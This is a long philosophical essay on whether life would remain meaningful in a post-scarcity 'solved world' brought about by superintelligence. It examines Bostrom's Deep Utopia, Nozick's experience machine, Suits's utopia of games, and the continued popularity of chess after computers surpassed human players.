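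Unemployment seems a more direct test, because it takes away the work itself. In 1931 and 1932 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory had closed. They collected household budgets and diaries of how people spent the day, and timed villagers walking down the main street. People had more free time but did less with it. Library loans, for example, fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. But the villagers had lost their wages along with their work, so their apathy shows the combined effect of poverty and idleness. They lived on small relief payments, worried about food, and belonged to a society that expected men to have jobs.

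To isolate the effect of abundance, researchers would need people who had plenty, could refuse any duty, and lived among others who thought this normal. Chautauqua came fairly close, but people went there for a summer holiday, and James's reaction is that of one visitor.

Even if boredom were a serious danger, it would be no reason to keep disease or war, since any absorbing activity would prevent it just as well. Fukuyama himself wanted constructive outlets for people who need to feel superior to others. The argument's first premise would also be false if technology gave people plasticity, the ability to reshape their own minds, because they could then choose to stay interested. Bostrom makes this part of his answer. Someone might object that a person altered to find counting blades of grass fascinating has stopped feeling bored but gained nothing worth the attention. That may be true, but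 the objection is now that the person's life lacks something valuable, and whoever makes it must explain what that is.

### Courage, sacrifice and achievement

One account, which philosophers would call a constitutive argument, is that difficulty is part of what some goods are. Nobody can be brave where there is nothing to fear, or make a sacrifice by giving up something they don't value, and finishing a task is hardly an achievement if failure was impossible. The other premises are that courage, sacrifice and achievement are good in themselves, and that a settled world would contain no real difficulty or possible loss. It follows that such a world would lack these goods.

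Plasticity does little to weaken this argument. Engineers might give everyone a brave character, or a vivid false memory of pulling a child from a river, but nobody would have rescued a child. However, the argument shows only that these goods would be missing. To reach premise 5, the pessimist must add that no life is worth having without them, which is very hard to believe. A happy five-year-old has sacrificed nothing and achieved little, yet her life is plainly worth living.

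The value of struggle is also a poor reason for keeping disease or war. People admire a nurse who risks infection because she is saving patients from something terrible. If her courage made the epidemic worth having, she would be doing harm by helping to end it. Suppose an epidemic kills a million people and lets 10,000 nurses be heroic. Anyone who would keep it for that reason must value one nurse's heroism above 100 lives, and the nurses themselves would object. James himself came to see his longing for savagery as the mistake of someone watching from a safe distance.

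Some difficulty would remain even in a rich and safe society. Telling a friend an unwelcome truth would still take courage, and no machine can guarantee that love will be returned. The philosopher Todd May, writing about immortality, expects close relationships to become less serious when less is at stake. Parents and children, for instance, might drift apart if children could survive without their parents. But most adults can already survive without their parents, and many remain devoted to them. People can also look for difficulty, as mountaineers do, though a danger they could have avoided by staying at home may not be worth as much as one they had to face.

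The constitutive argument is therefore right that something of value would be lost. A world where nobody needed rescuing would have fewer heroes than ours, and someone could regret that and still be very glad to live there.

### Feeling good things only by contrast

Mill's fear that pleasures would fade without privation depends on the claim that people can feel something as good only by comparison with something worse. If that is true, and a world without struggle contains nothing worse, its inhabitants will be unable to enjoy what they have.

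The first premise is partly true. Water tastes best to a thirsty person, and Mill noticed that a tune loses its charm through repetition. But ordinary thirst provides enough contrast without a drought, and Mill's remedies for the tune were to stop listening for a while or find a new one. The contrast might also be between a good day and a better one, or between the present and a past that people know from history books. Even someone who accepts the whole argument has reason to keep only very mild discomforts, not diseases such as cancer.

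If people can feel good only by contrast with feeling bad, they should also feel bad only by contrast with feeling good. A person who had been in pain since birth would then not mind it, which is absurd. The plausible version of the premise is that human brains get used to things. This is a fact about how brains happen to work, and people who could redesign their brains might be able to change it. Even without such a change, Mill took a pleasure in Wordsworth's poetry that did not depend on anyone being worse off, and he concluded that it would last after the greater evils of life had gone.

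### Unfinished business

The last argument is about the shape of a life or a history. Its premises are that a story is worth continuing only while important tasks remain, and that a settled civilisation would have finished them. The conclusion is that such a civilisation might be comfortable, but there would be no point in its continuing.

Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops a milder form of the first premise from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped while some of its long endeavours were incomplete. Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing an activity from the value of advancing towards a goal. Art, in Knutzen's view, has "perpetuation-value", meaning that it is good for people to go on making it, even though they could never complete it. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux cave that artists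 had learned nothing in 12,000 years. Science has "progress-value" because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature and can get closer to it.

Progress-value exists only if the goal is worth reaching. Having started up a mountain does not by itself give a climber a reason to continue, so completing the climb must be worthwhile in some way. Knutzen's view therefore implies that completion can be valuable, which is a problem for the pessimist. A civilisation that understood nature would have what its scientists had been working for. Anyone who saw this as a disaster would seem to have cared more about being busy than about understanding nature, much as the young Mill had relied on reform never being complete.

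People born after humanity's long projects were finished would still have missed something. Knutzen compares these projects to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which early runners share in a victory they do not live to see. People born after the race ends cannot take part in it. Changing how they feel about science would not help, because their feelings do not determine whether any of it remains to be done. They could erase their knowledge of physics to discover it again, but they would lose the understanding that had made the search worthwhile.

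This argument does not support keeping old evils as material for the story. Knutzen holds that ending hunger may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but that it is something people must do if human history continues, not a reason for it to continue. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason, and that question would be just as open if doctors cured every disease tomorrow.

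Science may never be finished, in which case the second premise is false. But Knutzen also considers what would follow if it were true. In one thought experiment, humanity reaches a point a million years from now when no further important cultural development is possible. History would have lost one sort of meaning, but people might still enjoy friendship, make art and contemplate the quantum world, and their own lives could be full of meaning. If civilisation reached a "stable equilibrium point" with no valuable shared tasks left, the happiness of the people alive at the time could still be a reason to regret extinction, though unfinished business no longer would be.

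## Bostrom's solved world

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) is the best-known account of life after people run out of necessary tasks. Bostrom supposes that humanity develops superintelligence safely and uses it well. In the resulting "solved world", no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can reshape human nature as they like. The book takes the form of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, and a dean stops the last lecture before Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life.

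In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom said he was not trying to sell utopia. He is optimistic that life in a solved world could be wonderful, but thinks people might have to give up or rethink some of their values to live it. He also said ending the suffering of people and animals might be reason enough to want such a world. In the book, he mostly sets that benefit aside and asks what positive goods would remain. That question is a fair test of premise 5, since a world could be free of cancer and still contain nothing that made life worth living.

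### From plenty to plasticity

Bostrom orders utopias from modest to extreme. In a post-scarcity world, people have plenty of everything they need. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, recalls the medieval Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. A medieval peasant might think that anyone today with a full refrigerator already lived there.

In a post-work world, machines also do the jobs. Abundance alone does not bring this about. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then. They have mostly chosen to buy more instead, partly to outdo their neighbours. More wealth cannot satisfy everyone who wants to outdo others, because two billionaires cannot both own the world's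 longest yacht. People in a post-work world might still want more money, but they could not earn it, because nobody would have a reason to hire them.

Bostrom suggests a few exceptions, such as priests, prostitutes and politicians, because people may insist on a human in these jobs. The writer Calum Chace points out in his review that conscious machines could threaten even these.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and thinks a change of culture could deal with it. Schools would teach children to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation instead of preparing them for employment. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* highlights his observation that children and pensioners already live without jobs, and few people regard that as a failure. People who had lost their jobs could still shop, keep fit, learn Spanish and bring up a family.

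In a post-instrumental world, these activities lose their practical point too, which Bostrom calls "deep redundancy". An AI that knew a shopper's taste could choose a better coat than they would. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles during sleep, and a machine could teach them Spanish by editing their brain. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom said that such editing would be a task for mature superintelligence. The machine would have to read an enormous number of connections between brain cells, work out what they encoded, and change them without damaging the person's memories or personality. Once it could do this, people could still study Spanish in the old way, but they would no longer need to.

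Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's hard outer skeleton, which keeps the soft parts in shape. Tedious tasks such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth give a day some structure. He asks whether people without such needs would turn into contented "pleasure blobs".

The highest level is the plastic world, where people can also redesign their bodies and minds, so someone who felt useless could remove the feeling.

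### When a machine is the better parent

Few parents see raising their children as a chore they would gladly hand over, so parenting is a hard test of Bostrom's argument. He imagines that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent, one that would never be tired or impatient. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, pictures it as a nanny with all the right flaws.

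A father bathes his small daughter mainly because she needs a bath. If a machine could do it more safely and make her laugh more, her need would no longer be a reason for him to do it himself, and his love for her would become a reason to let the machine take over. Bostrom therefore suggests that parents who insisted on doing such work themselves might be "slightly harming" their child each time.

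One reason to keep the father, Bostrom says in the interview with Bi, is that people value their connection with one particular person, not only the services that person provides. Suppose someone secretly replaced the father with a robot that looked the same and was better at everything. The daughter might never notice, but she would have lost her father. Anyone who cares whether relationships are real therefore has a reason to object to the exchange.

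This reply works best for families that already exist. If a machine had cared for a baby since birth, her closest relationship would be with the machine, and a father who took over later would interrupt it. Parents would therefore need to be involved from the start and accept that some of their care was worse than the machine's. That does not seem monstrous, since many parents today help with homework that a professional tutor would explain better, and nobody accuses them of harming the child. The machine could also watch for fevers at night and leave the bedtime story to the father.

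Chace notes that parenting would still fill only part of a very long life. Someone who lived for 1,000 years and spent 40 of them raising children would have 96% of their life left over.

### Pleasure, activity and games

Bostrom answers the problem of purpose with what he calls "five rings of defence". Anyone who is satisfied with the first doesn't need the others.

One good in Bostrom's solved world is pleasure. Mature technology could make people feel far better than anyone does now, for as long as they liked. Bostrom thinks this might be the most important good, and that people who look down on it might change their minds after trying it. But their new opinion would be weak evidence, since drugs also change the judgement of people who take them. Pleasure would end boredom and misery, but it wouldn't give people anything in particular to be pleased about.

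Richer experience would supply that. People with enhanced minds could enjoy beauty, understand difficult truths and admire goodness more deeply than anyone can today. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity. Bostrom points out that in some traditional ideas of heaven, people contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result. People living like this would be appreciating something worthwhile, but they would still only be observing it.

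People would stop being spectators if they did things for the sake of doing them. A couple dancing in their kitchen lose nothing if a machine dances better, because they aren't dancing to get it done. Alexander pictures a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog, plays snooker and ends the day with Jane Austen by the fire. Such pleasures may also last. Bostrom imagines someone drinking their 162,330th cup of tea on their 200th birthday, and suggests that it may be worth as much as a cup from a century before. The aristocrat's day is pleasant and active, but he has nothing to achieve.

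People can give themselves something to achieve by setting a goal, and Bostrom calls this artificial purpose. Nobody needs a ball to go into 18 holes, but a golfer who adopts that goal and the rule that only a club may move the ball has a reason to practise and a chance of failing. The rule also keeps machines from making the golfer redundant, since someone who asked a robot to drop the ball in the hole would not have played golf. The philosopher Bernard Suits had earlier defined games in much the same way.

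Alexander doubts that sport would stay exciting. If scientists could calculate from a person's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, a weightlifting contest would mostly show who had never missed a training session. If athletes used artificial bodies, the richest might buy the best one. Team games would be harder to predict, and competitors could agree to use similar bodies and not look at the forecasts, though somebody would have to enforce the agreement. Even if the results stayed uncertain, nobody outside the game would need either side to win.

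Bostrom briefly suggests that people who want real danger could have zones without any utopian technology, where a climber who falls can die. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but notes that a dying climber may regret the choice and beg for help. Rescuers would then have to either let someone die for the sake of a rule or step in, which would mean the danger was never quite real.

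### Tasks that only one person can do

Some people will still feel that golf is a made-up purpose and that feeding a hungry person is a real one. Bostrom's last defence is that cultural and social ties would leave people a few natural purposes, which they don't have to invent for themselves.

Bostrom explains the simplest case in the Clearer Thinking interview. *A* wants *B*'s wishes to come true, and *B* wants *A* to do something personally. This gives *A* a task that no technology can take over, because *B* doesn't want a machine to do it. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple asked their friend because they wanted to hear what the friend thought.

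People could even create such tasks as gifts. Alexander imagines someone promising to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a real reason to climb it. He finds this gimmicky. Plasticity makes the problem worse, because a person who could change their wishes at will could also stop being sad at any moment, and the friend might reasonably ask them to do that instead.

Natural purposes are therefore stronger when the person has a good reason to keep the wish. A mother who wants her son to speak at her birthday party would probably refuse to edit away the wish, because caring who speaks is part of loving him. The wishes of the dead are safer still, since nobody can ask the dead to change them. Alexander mentions a hard-working grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her, which robots cannot do for them.

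Traditions work in a similar way. If a community built robots to perform its ceremonies and stayed at home, the tradition would end, even if the robots made no mistakes. Religious duties are the clearest example, and Alexander suspects that they would not survive a great increase in knowledge. They would lapse if everyone learned that there was no God, and going to church might feel like paying taxes if everyone learned exactly what God required. The worry about knowing exactly what God requires seems weaker. A man who knows exactly which flowers his wife likes can still give them out of love, and a believer with no unmet needs could still pray in thanks.

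These purposes are smaller than curing a disease or ending a war, but Bostrom thinks it would be right to give them more weight in a solved world. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but invisible until the sun goes down. Suffering and danger now take up so much attention that people rarely notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape.

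A retired surgeon may have more time for family customs without finding them as important as surgery was. Bostrom therefore also needs to show that quiet values are already worth a great deal and that people underrate them. That is plausible for friendship and family, which many people say on reflection that they neglected, but it is harder to believe of every ceremony. Alexander argues more simply, in Bostrom's favour, that most people today do not transform the lives of strangers either, and they seem to cope.

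AI companions could also compete with human friends, since they could become more charming and attentive than most people. Greenberg said that talking to one would lose much of its meaning for him if it was not conscious. Bostrom replied that people might eventually stop asking whether their companions are conscious, and that some might in fact be. He wonders whether the preference for human company is just the prejudice of a generation that grew up without an alternative. But if the companions were conscious, they could have wishes about their human friends, which could give those friends new things to do.

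### Boredom, emptiness and the experience machine

Much of the disagreement about solved worlds comes from treating several goods as one. Bostrom discusses interest, fulfilment, purpose and meaning separately, and plasticity affects each differently.

An activity can be uninteresting even when it fascinates the person doing it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a character called Peer rewires his own mind so that carving chair legs thrills him, and he carves hundreds of thousands of them. He is never bored, but an observer would call his life profoundly boring. According to Chace, Bostrom concludes that people who could rewire their minds this way could abolish boredom but not "boringness".

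Fulfilment, as philosophers often use the word, involves developing one's abilities or realising one's hopes. Peer may be fulfilled as a carver, but he has neglected his other abilities. Bostrom describes purpose as a worthwhile aim that takes effort over time and draws on a person's capacities. A plastic world can produce the feeling of purpose at will, but it cannot make an aim worthwhile just by making someone want it. The same is true of meaning. Alexander notes that people often describe a drug trip as the most meaningful experience of their lives, and a solved world could supply such experiences every day. The worry is that its inhabitants would feel that their lives were meaningful and be mistaken.

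In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument that feelings are not enough for a good life. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Someone inside it would believe they were really writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

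If Nozick is right, pleasure alone does not make a good life. But most of a solved world is not an experience machine, since people there can climb real mountains and have real friends. His objection is serious if the case for a solved world rests only on pleasure, the first of Bostrom's defences, but much weaker if the case also includes activity, games and other people.

Nozick imagined two more machines that come closer to Bostrom's world. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, which is roughly what plasticity offers. A result machine would produce in the world any result that its user would have produced, which is roughly what post-instrumentality means. He did not think these would complete a good life either, and he was disturbed that machines would be living people's lives for them. Bostrom's best answer is that nobody would have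 to use the result machine for everything. It could bathe a child, for example, without replacing her father.

People may also be reluctant to plug in partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their life outside, nearly half chose to stay in. If reality were all that mattered to them, almost everyone should have wanted to leave. Those who stayed may have been thinking of friends they would lose, so the result does not show that reality is worthless.

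Alexander reverses Nozick's idea by imagining people who enter a machine to find difficulty. A bored resident of utopia might forget who they were and live for a century as Napoleon, in an improved version of his life with no dull days and more consequences for every decision. This would restore the feeling of high stakes but not the stakes themselves, unless the simulated soldiers were conscious, in which case their deaths would be a strong reason not to run the simulation.

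Plasticity can reduce emptiness as well as boredom. Engineers could not make chair legs worth a lifetime's devotion, but they could help Peer to love music, mathematics or his neighbours instead. His interest would then be a fitting response to something good. He might become wiser this way than most people do by growing up. He still could not make the world much better, because machines would already have done so.

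This missing contribution matters to Thaddeus Metz, a leading theorist of meaning in life. In a review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that on Metz's theory a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If all human effort is redundant, lives in a solved world fail this condition. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that a solved world would offer more to love. On his own theory, meaning is "encompassing transcendental purpose", which must occupy much of a person's time and energy and reach beyond their everyday concerns. A life of devotion to God or to beauty might qualify without producing anything.

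Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. He adds that Bostrom does not explain how to weigh meaning against other goods, so readers cannot tell whether great beauty and pleasure would make up for a shortage of meaning. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to rank a solved world against other good futures. But it does not support premise 5, because a life full of love, beauty, music and friendship can be well worth having even if Metz is right that it has less meaning than a doctor's life today.

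### Would anyone like us live there?

Hanson complains on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom asks how people very much like himself would want to live for aeons. He notes that Bostrom writes little in the book about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in other times have wanted badly. Hanson is more curious about what far more capable beings would do, and he expects their values to be very different. Davis agrees that human nature would not stay fixed. She argues that people who reached a plastic world would want to change, and that most of its inhabitants would be new kinds of being.

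Bostrom does not assume that people would stay as they are. His ladder includes the plastic world because they could change, and he told Clearer Thinking that the life that made sense there would differ significantly from familiar human life. The book also includes a fable about a space heater that inherits a fortune. Its trustees have to spend the money for its benefit, so they gradually make it superintelligent. Bostrom uses the story to ask whether they should have let it remain a heater if it had wished to. Davis is right, however, that in the main lectures Bostrom worries mostly about human shopping, study and parenting.

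A better reply is that people alive today have to judge possible futures by values they now hold or could come to accept, not by the values of beings who do not exist yet. If people changed slowly, for reasons they understood at each step, they might become very strange without losing anything they regretted losing. Bostrom suggests something like this when he writes that people should ask for the best trajectory rather than the best state. This answers Hanson's complaint about what is valuable, but not his prediction that creatures like us are unlikely to remain rich, peaceful and in control for long.

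Another objection concerns the people who have to live through the change. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, disputes the common argument that people who lose their jobs can find meaning in hobbies, families and clubs. He argues that people build their identities over many years in a particular society, so a new source of meaning may not make up for an old one. For example, pottery may not make up for a translator's loss of her profession, even if it is just as worthwhile. Scripter calls large, sudden losses of this kind "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes". The philosopher Lederman (2026) writes in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that, about once a week, he already finds himself frozen with dread at the thought that everyone will lose their job.

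Scripter limits his argument to a transitional period, in which many people have lost their work but many others still have theirs. Nobody born into a settled solved world would have a lost career to mourn. The translator might live there too, if medicine had ended ageing. She would then have thousands of years to form new attachments. Scripter's argument gives a reason to make the change slowly, but no reason to think she would fail.

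Agatonović (2025) makes the stronger claim that human meaning and value are intrinsically tied to work, and that Bostrom's thought experiment overlooks this. If "work" means paid employment, children and pensioners are obvious counterexamples. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Scripter quotes, adds that people already achieve excellence and win respect through volunteering and hobbies. If "work" means any serious effort to make or master something, people in a solved world could still do it, although they would know that a machine could do it better. Agatonović would need to show that effort is worthless unless it is necessary, and an amateur pianist who practises for years despite having better recordings to listen to is evidence against that.

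Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom missed an easier answer. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which the book mentions only briefly. If they are right, someone who no longer needed a purpose might have become wiser, and much of the problem would come from the habits of busy modern societies. However, those traditions usually ask for years of discipline, and a plastic mind could imitate the resulting calm in a second. Peer raises much the same question of whether the imitation is as valuable as the calm that comes from discipline.

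### If nobody has solved governance

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that *Deep Utopia* "brackets" the problems of controlling AI, governing its use and treating digital minds well. He thinks most effort should still go into solving these problems, but he wanted somebody to ask what would come afterward. The book therefore gives reasons to doubt premise 5 but almost no evidence that a solved world would last.

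Population growth could undo a solved world fairly quickly. Suppose everyone has a million times what they need to survive, and total output can no longer grow. If the population grew by 1% a year, the surplus would be gone in about 1,400 years. Digital minds that doubled their numbers every year would use it up in 20. A lasting utopia would need either an authority able to limit births and copies or voluntary restraint. Nearly everyone would have to choose to have few descendants, because the exceptions would multiply. Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom raises this Malthusian danger but leaves readers unable to tell how painful the remedy would be.

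A solved world would also need protection from faster-growing rivals, and enforcing limits on weapons or copying might require close surveillance. Bostrom says there are obvious ways for such surveillance to become dystopian, but he also compares it to life in a small village, where everyone knows what everyone else is like and a cheat cannot move on to a new victim. Unlike villagers who hate their neighbours, though, people could not leave if a single system watched the whole world. Bostrom's instinct is to side with the rebels against the state, but on reflection he is unsure which arrangement would make the future go best.

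Ownership would also matter more. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, objects that some people in utopia will be "more equal than others". Inequality would be tolerable if it only meant that some people had more luxuries. It would be much more serious if a few people controlled the machines that provide everyone's food, keep the peace and adjust people's minds.

Alexander suggests politics as a source of purpose that Bostrom barely discusses. Citizens would still have to decide whether to rescue the dying climber, and a machine could not determine what they wanted without asking them. But deep redundancy would affect politics too, because an AI auditor would be much better than a citizen at finding fraud in the public accounts. People would therefore have to trust machines to check whether machines were following human instructions. They could have several independent AI auditors check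 one another, but they would need to set this up while they could still judge the auditors' work.

Plasticity would be especially dangerous if it arrived before good government. If rulers designed their subjects' preferences, as MacAskill fears a future dictator might, an outsider could not tell from people's happiness whether they lived in a utopia. Better evidence would be whether they could still hear criticism of their rulers, refuse changes to their own minds, and leave.

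## A life of games, and the evidence from chess, Go and mathematics

Long before Bostrom wrote about artificial purpose, Bernard Suits based a utopia on it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he argues that people with nothing they had to do would play games, and that a life of games is the ideal of existence. If he is right, people in a stable and kind world could still strive, because they could choose difficulties that they no longer had to face.

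### Suits's utopia

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Bostrom's golfer fits this definition, since the rules of golf forbid the easiest ways of getting a ball into a hole. Suits adds that players must accept the rules willingly, because without them there would be no game. In *Games and the Good*, the philosophers Hurka and Tasioulas debate what makes playing games worthwhile. Hurka illustrates the need for willingness with a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer would much rather have the machine, so he is not playing a game.

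The hero of Suits's book is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who has no food in winter because he played all summer while the ant worked. Suits takes the grasshopper's side. He argues that prudent people give up good things such as leisure only when they must, and try to make these sacrifices as rare as possible. The purpose of work is therefore to make work unnecessary. In Suits's utopia nobody needs to work, because machines read people's thoughts and supply whatever they want, and computers hold the answer to every scientific question.

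Someone who loves carpentry might still build a house there. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*, a review of the book, compares this to basketball. A team that used a ladder to drop the ball through the hoop would score more often but would not be playing basketball. The carpenter could have a house instantly but hammers in every nail anyway, so carpentry has become a game. A scientist who ignored the stored answers and ran the experiments would also be playing a game.

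Games would plausibly be one good among several in utopia, though Suits thinks they are all that would be left. He argues that art needs human frustration and moral dilemmas for its subject matter, and that even love and friendship would disappear along with scarcity. This is hard to believe, because two friends who lack nothing can still enjoy a long walk together, and a painter can find a subject in a bowl of pears. Games don't have to be the only good left to answer someone who thinks utopia would have no place for effort.

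Suits doubted that people could bear a life of games. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes a passage in which the inhabitants of his utopia decide that lives that are merely games are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers. They pass laws against the machines and eventually forget that carpentry was ever a game. In a darker version, people who realise that they have only been playing immediately vanish.

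This would be an unusual way for a good state to fail. It would need no rival or tyrant, because citizens who missed being useful would bring back scarcity themselves. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) describes a gentler transition, found in a sequel that Suits left unpublished. New utopians would act out their old jobs as a sort of "occupational methadone" until they were ready for better games.

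According to Research Outreach (2020), Deborah Vossen thinks Suits leaves people with a choice between delusion and oblivion. As a way out, she suggests treating "being-in-the-zone" as the goal of life. She means a state of mind in which a person contemplates goods such as truth, beauty and love, and utopians would design games to produce it. Contemplating real beauty may well be worthwhile, but if people are unhappy because their efforts achieve nothing, absorption only distracts them from the problem.

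### Difficulty and play

Hurka explains the value of games through achievement. Tying a shoelace is not an achievement for most people, but building a successful business is, and he thinks this is largely because it is harder. Hard tasks usually require someone to meet many smaller goals on the way to a larger one.

He illustrates this with a simple model. Someone who achieves seven unrelated goals, each worth one unit, gets a total of 7. If the goals instead form a pyramid, with four small ones serving as means to two larger ones and those two as means to a final one, each goal gains an extra unit for every goal beneath it. The bottom four are still worth 1 each, the middle two are worth 3 each and the top one is worth 7, which makes 17. If bad luck spoils only the final goal, the other six are still worth 10. So a player who narrowly loses a difficult match still gets much of the value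 of playing it.

Hurka says the numbers are artificial, but they show why golf is a better game than rock, paper, scissors. A golfer has to drive the ball a long way, escape from bunkers, putt accurately and plan ahead. Hurka adds that if difficulty is good, then loving an activity for its difficulty is also good, and amateurs typically love their games in this way.

None of this requires the final goal to matter, so a solved world could contain as much difficulty as anyone wanted. Hurka still thinks something would be missing. He argues that Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, even if their tasks were equally hard, because Mandela's success freed a nation. Utopians could play at medicine by following every step a doctor follows today, but if a button would have cured the patient anyway, they would not have the further good of having cured someone.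 This is the same kind of loss as in the constitutive argument about courage. Hurka accepts this loss and still thinks a utopia might be better on balance than any world where people need doctors.

Tasioulas thinks Hurka has things the wrong way round. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) recounts Tasioulas's example of Joe, who spends twelve hours a day counting blades of grass by hand and fasts every other day. Joe becomes ten times as good at this as an amateur, and he finds it fulfilling but not much fun. His task is difficult, yet it seems worthless. If Joe instead counted grass for no more than a week each year, enjoyed it, and competed against other people at an annual festival, his skill would begin to look like a real achievement. Tasioulas concludes that difficulty adds value only to an activity that is already worthwhile for some other reason, and that in games the reason is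 usually play. He also points out that pensioners at bingo and children playing blind man's buff are not trying to achieve much.

Ridge agrees that Joe's original project is worthless, but denies that play always explains the value of achievement. A bored professional footballer who plays only for the salary may still score a beautiful goal, and its beauty can make it a valuable achievement. When a chess player wins with an elegant combination and delights in it, the worth of the achievement also makes the delight better. Ridge calls this a "variable priority" view, because sometimes play explains the value of achievement and sometimes achievement helps to explain the value of play.

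The dispute affects how well games would survive in a solved world. If Hurka is right, any sufficiently complex challenge would be enough. If Tasioulas or Ridge is right, people would also need fun, beauty, company or some other reason to care. Some of Ridge's reasons, such as keeping fit, would disappear once machines could maintain everyone's muscles, though fun and beauty would remain. Joe's case therefore gives utopians a reason to choose their games carefully, but it doesn't suggest they would run out of good ones.

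Ridge also distinguishes achieving something from taking on an engaging challenge. Chess enthusiasts rarely say they play to collect achievements. They are more likely to say they enjoy the struggle, which is just as good a reason to play when they lose.

### Could anyone play games in utopia?

Erspamer and Ridge (2021), in *Are there really games in Utopia?*, argue that Suits's definitions contradict each other. Suits holds that the rules of a game must forbid more efficient methods, and that a method is inefficient only if it uses more of a limited resource than necessary. He needed the resource to be limited to explain why a man who takes the long way home isn't necessarily playing a game, because a man with plenty of time wastes nothing by doing so. But utopia has no scarcity of any kind, so no method there can be inefficient, and nobody there can play a game.

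Suits later described games as machines for producing scarcity. A card game, for example, allows only 52 cards, though the world has no shortage of them. Erspamer and Ridge reply that this does not solve the problem for either of a player's two goals. If the goal is to get a ball in a hole, utopia's machines can put it there without using up anything scarce. If the goal is to win at golf, the rules do not forbid any quicker way to win, because someone who breaks them has not won at golf.

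They suggest adopting Hurka's amendment, which replaces inefficiency with difficulty in Suits's definition of a game. Players would then accept the rules for the sake of the challenge, and a hole in one is hard even when golf balls are abundant. The amended definition may leave out some children's games, but children could still play them. So the contradiction comes from Suits's wording and doesn't threaten his utopia.

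Yorke raises the more serious doubt that nobody can know what utopian games would be like. Suits urged people to start designing "wonderful games" now, in case plenty arrived and left them with nothing to do. Yorke infers that Suits did not think old chores such as mending a sink would be interesting enough. The new games would have to avoid harm and wrongdoing, which excludes boxing and Diplomacy, a board game in which players deceive their allies. They would also have to avoid boredom, which Yorke thinks excludes games with a known winning strategy, games of pure chance, and eventually even chess, since utopians would have endless time to study it. The remaining games would belong to a culture so unlike the present one that people today cannot imagine it, and they have no good reason to accept an ideal they cannot imagine.

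John Danaher answers that Yorke excludes too much. Boxing is harmful partly because its injuries last, and advanced medicine might heal them within minutes. Bluffing in Diplomacy is not really lying, because all the players have agreed to a game in which nobody expects the truth. People can enjoy a game until they solve it, and then move on to another. Even if a machine solves a game first, its solution may be far too complicated for a person to use.

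Chess supports Danaher on this last point. It has about 10 to the power of 44 possible positions, and someone who studied one every second for a billion years would see only about 30 million billion. Players might get bored much sooner if they became so good that every game ended in a draw, but they could change the rules. Some grandmasters already play a version in which the pieces start in shuffled positions.

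Danaher also doubts that the culture of plenty would be so alien. Very rich people already live with almost no material scarcity, and everyone else can still understand them. He thinks people might never fully reach the condition Suits describes, because they turn wants into needs and would soon pursue status as urgently as they once pursued food. That would make utopia easier to understand but less peaceful than Suits hoped.

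Yorke (2018) offers his own, more charitable reading in *Bernard Suits on capacities*, in which designers create utopian games to draw out abilities that ordinary life leaves unused. He imagines a sport in which players control their moves by flexing their back muscles. Nobody knows whether it would be any good, but it is easy to understand, and a designer could start work on it now.

### Chess and Go after the machines

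Chess players have lived with superior machines for almost thirty years. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat anybody. People kept playing, and the website Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had reached 100 million members. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, but the figure is still very hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in a contest once a machine can win it. It does not show that computers made chess more popular, because the growth owed much to pandemic lockdowns and to *The Queen's Gambit*, a television drama about a chess prodigy.

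Audiences have stayed too, and they mostly want to watch people. Chess programs play one another in online championships at a higher standard than any grandmaster can reach, but far fewer people follow those games. Organisers of human tournaments search players for hidden devices. Spectators object to a player using a computer, even though it would improve the moves, because they came to see what a person could do.

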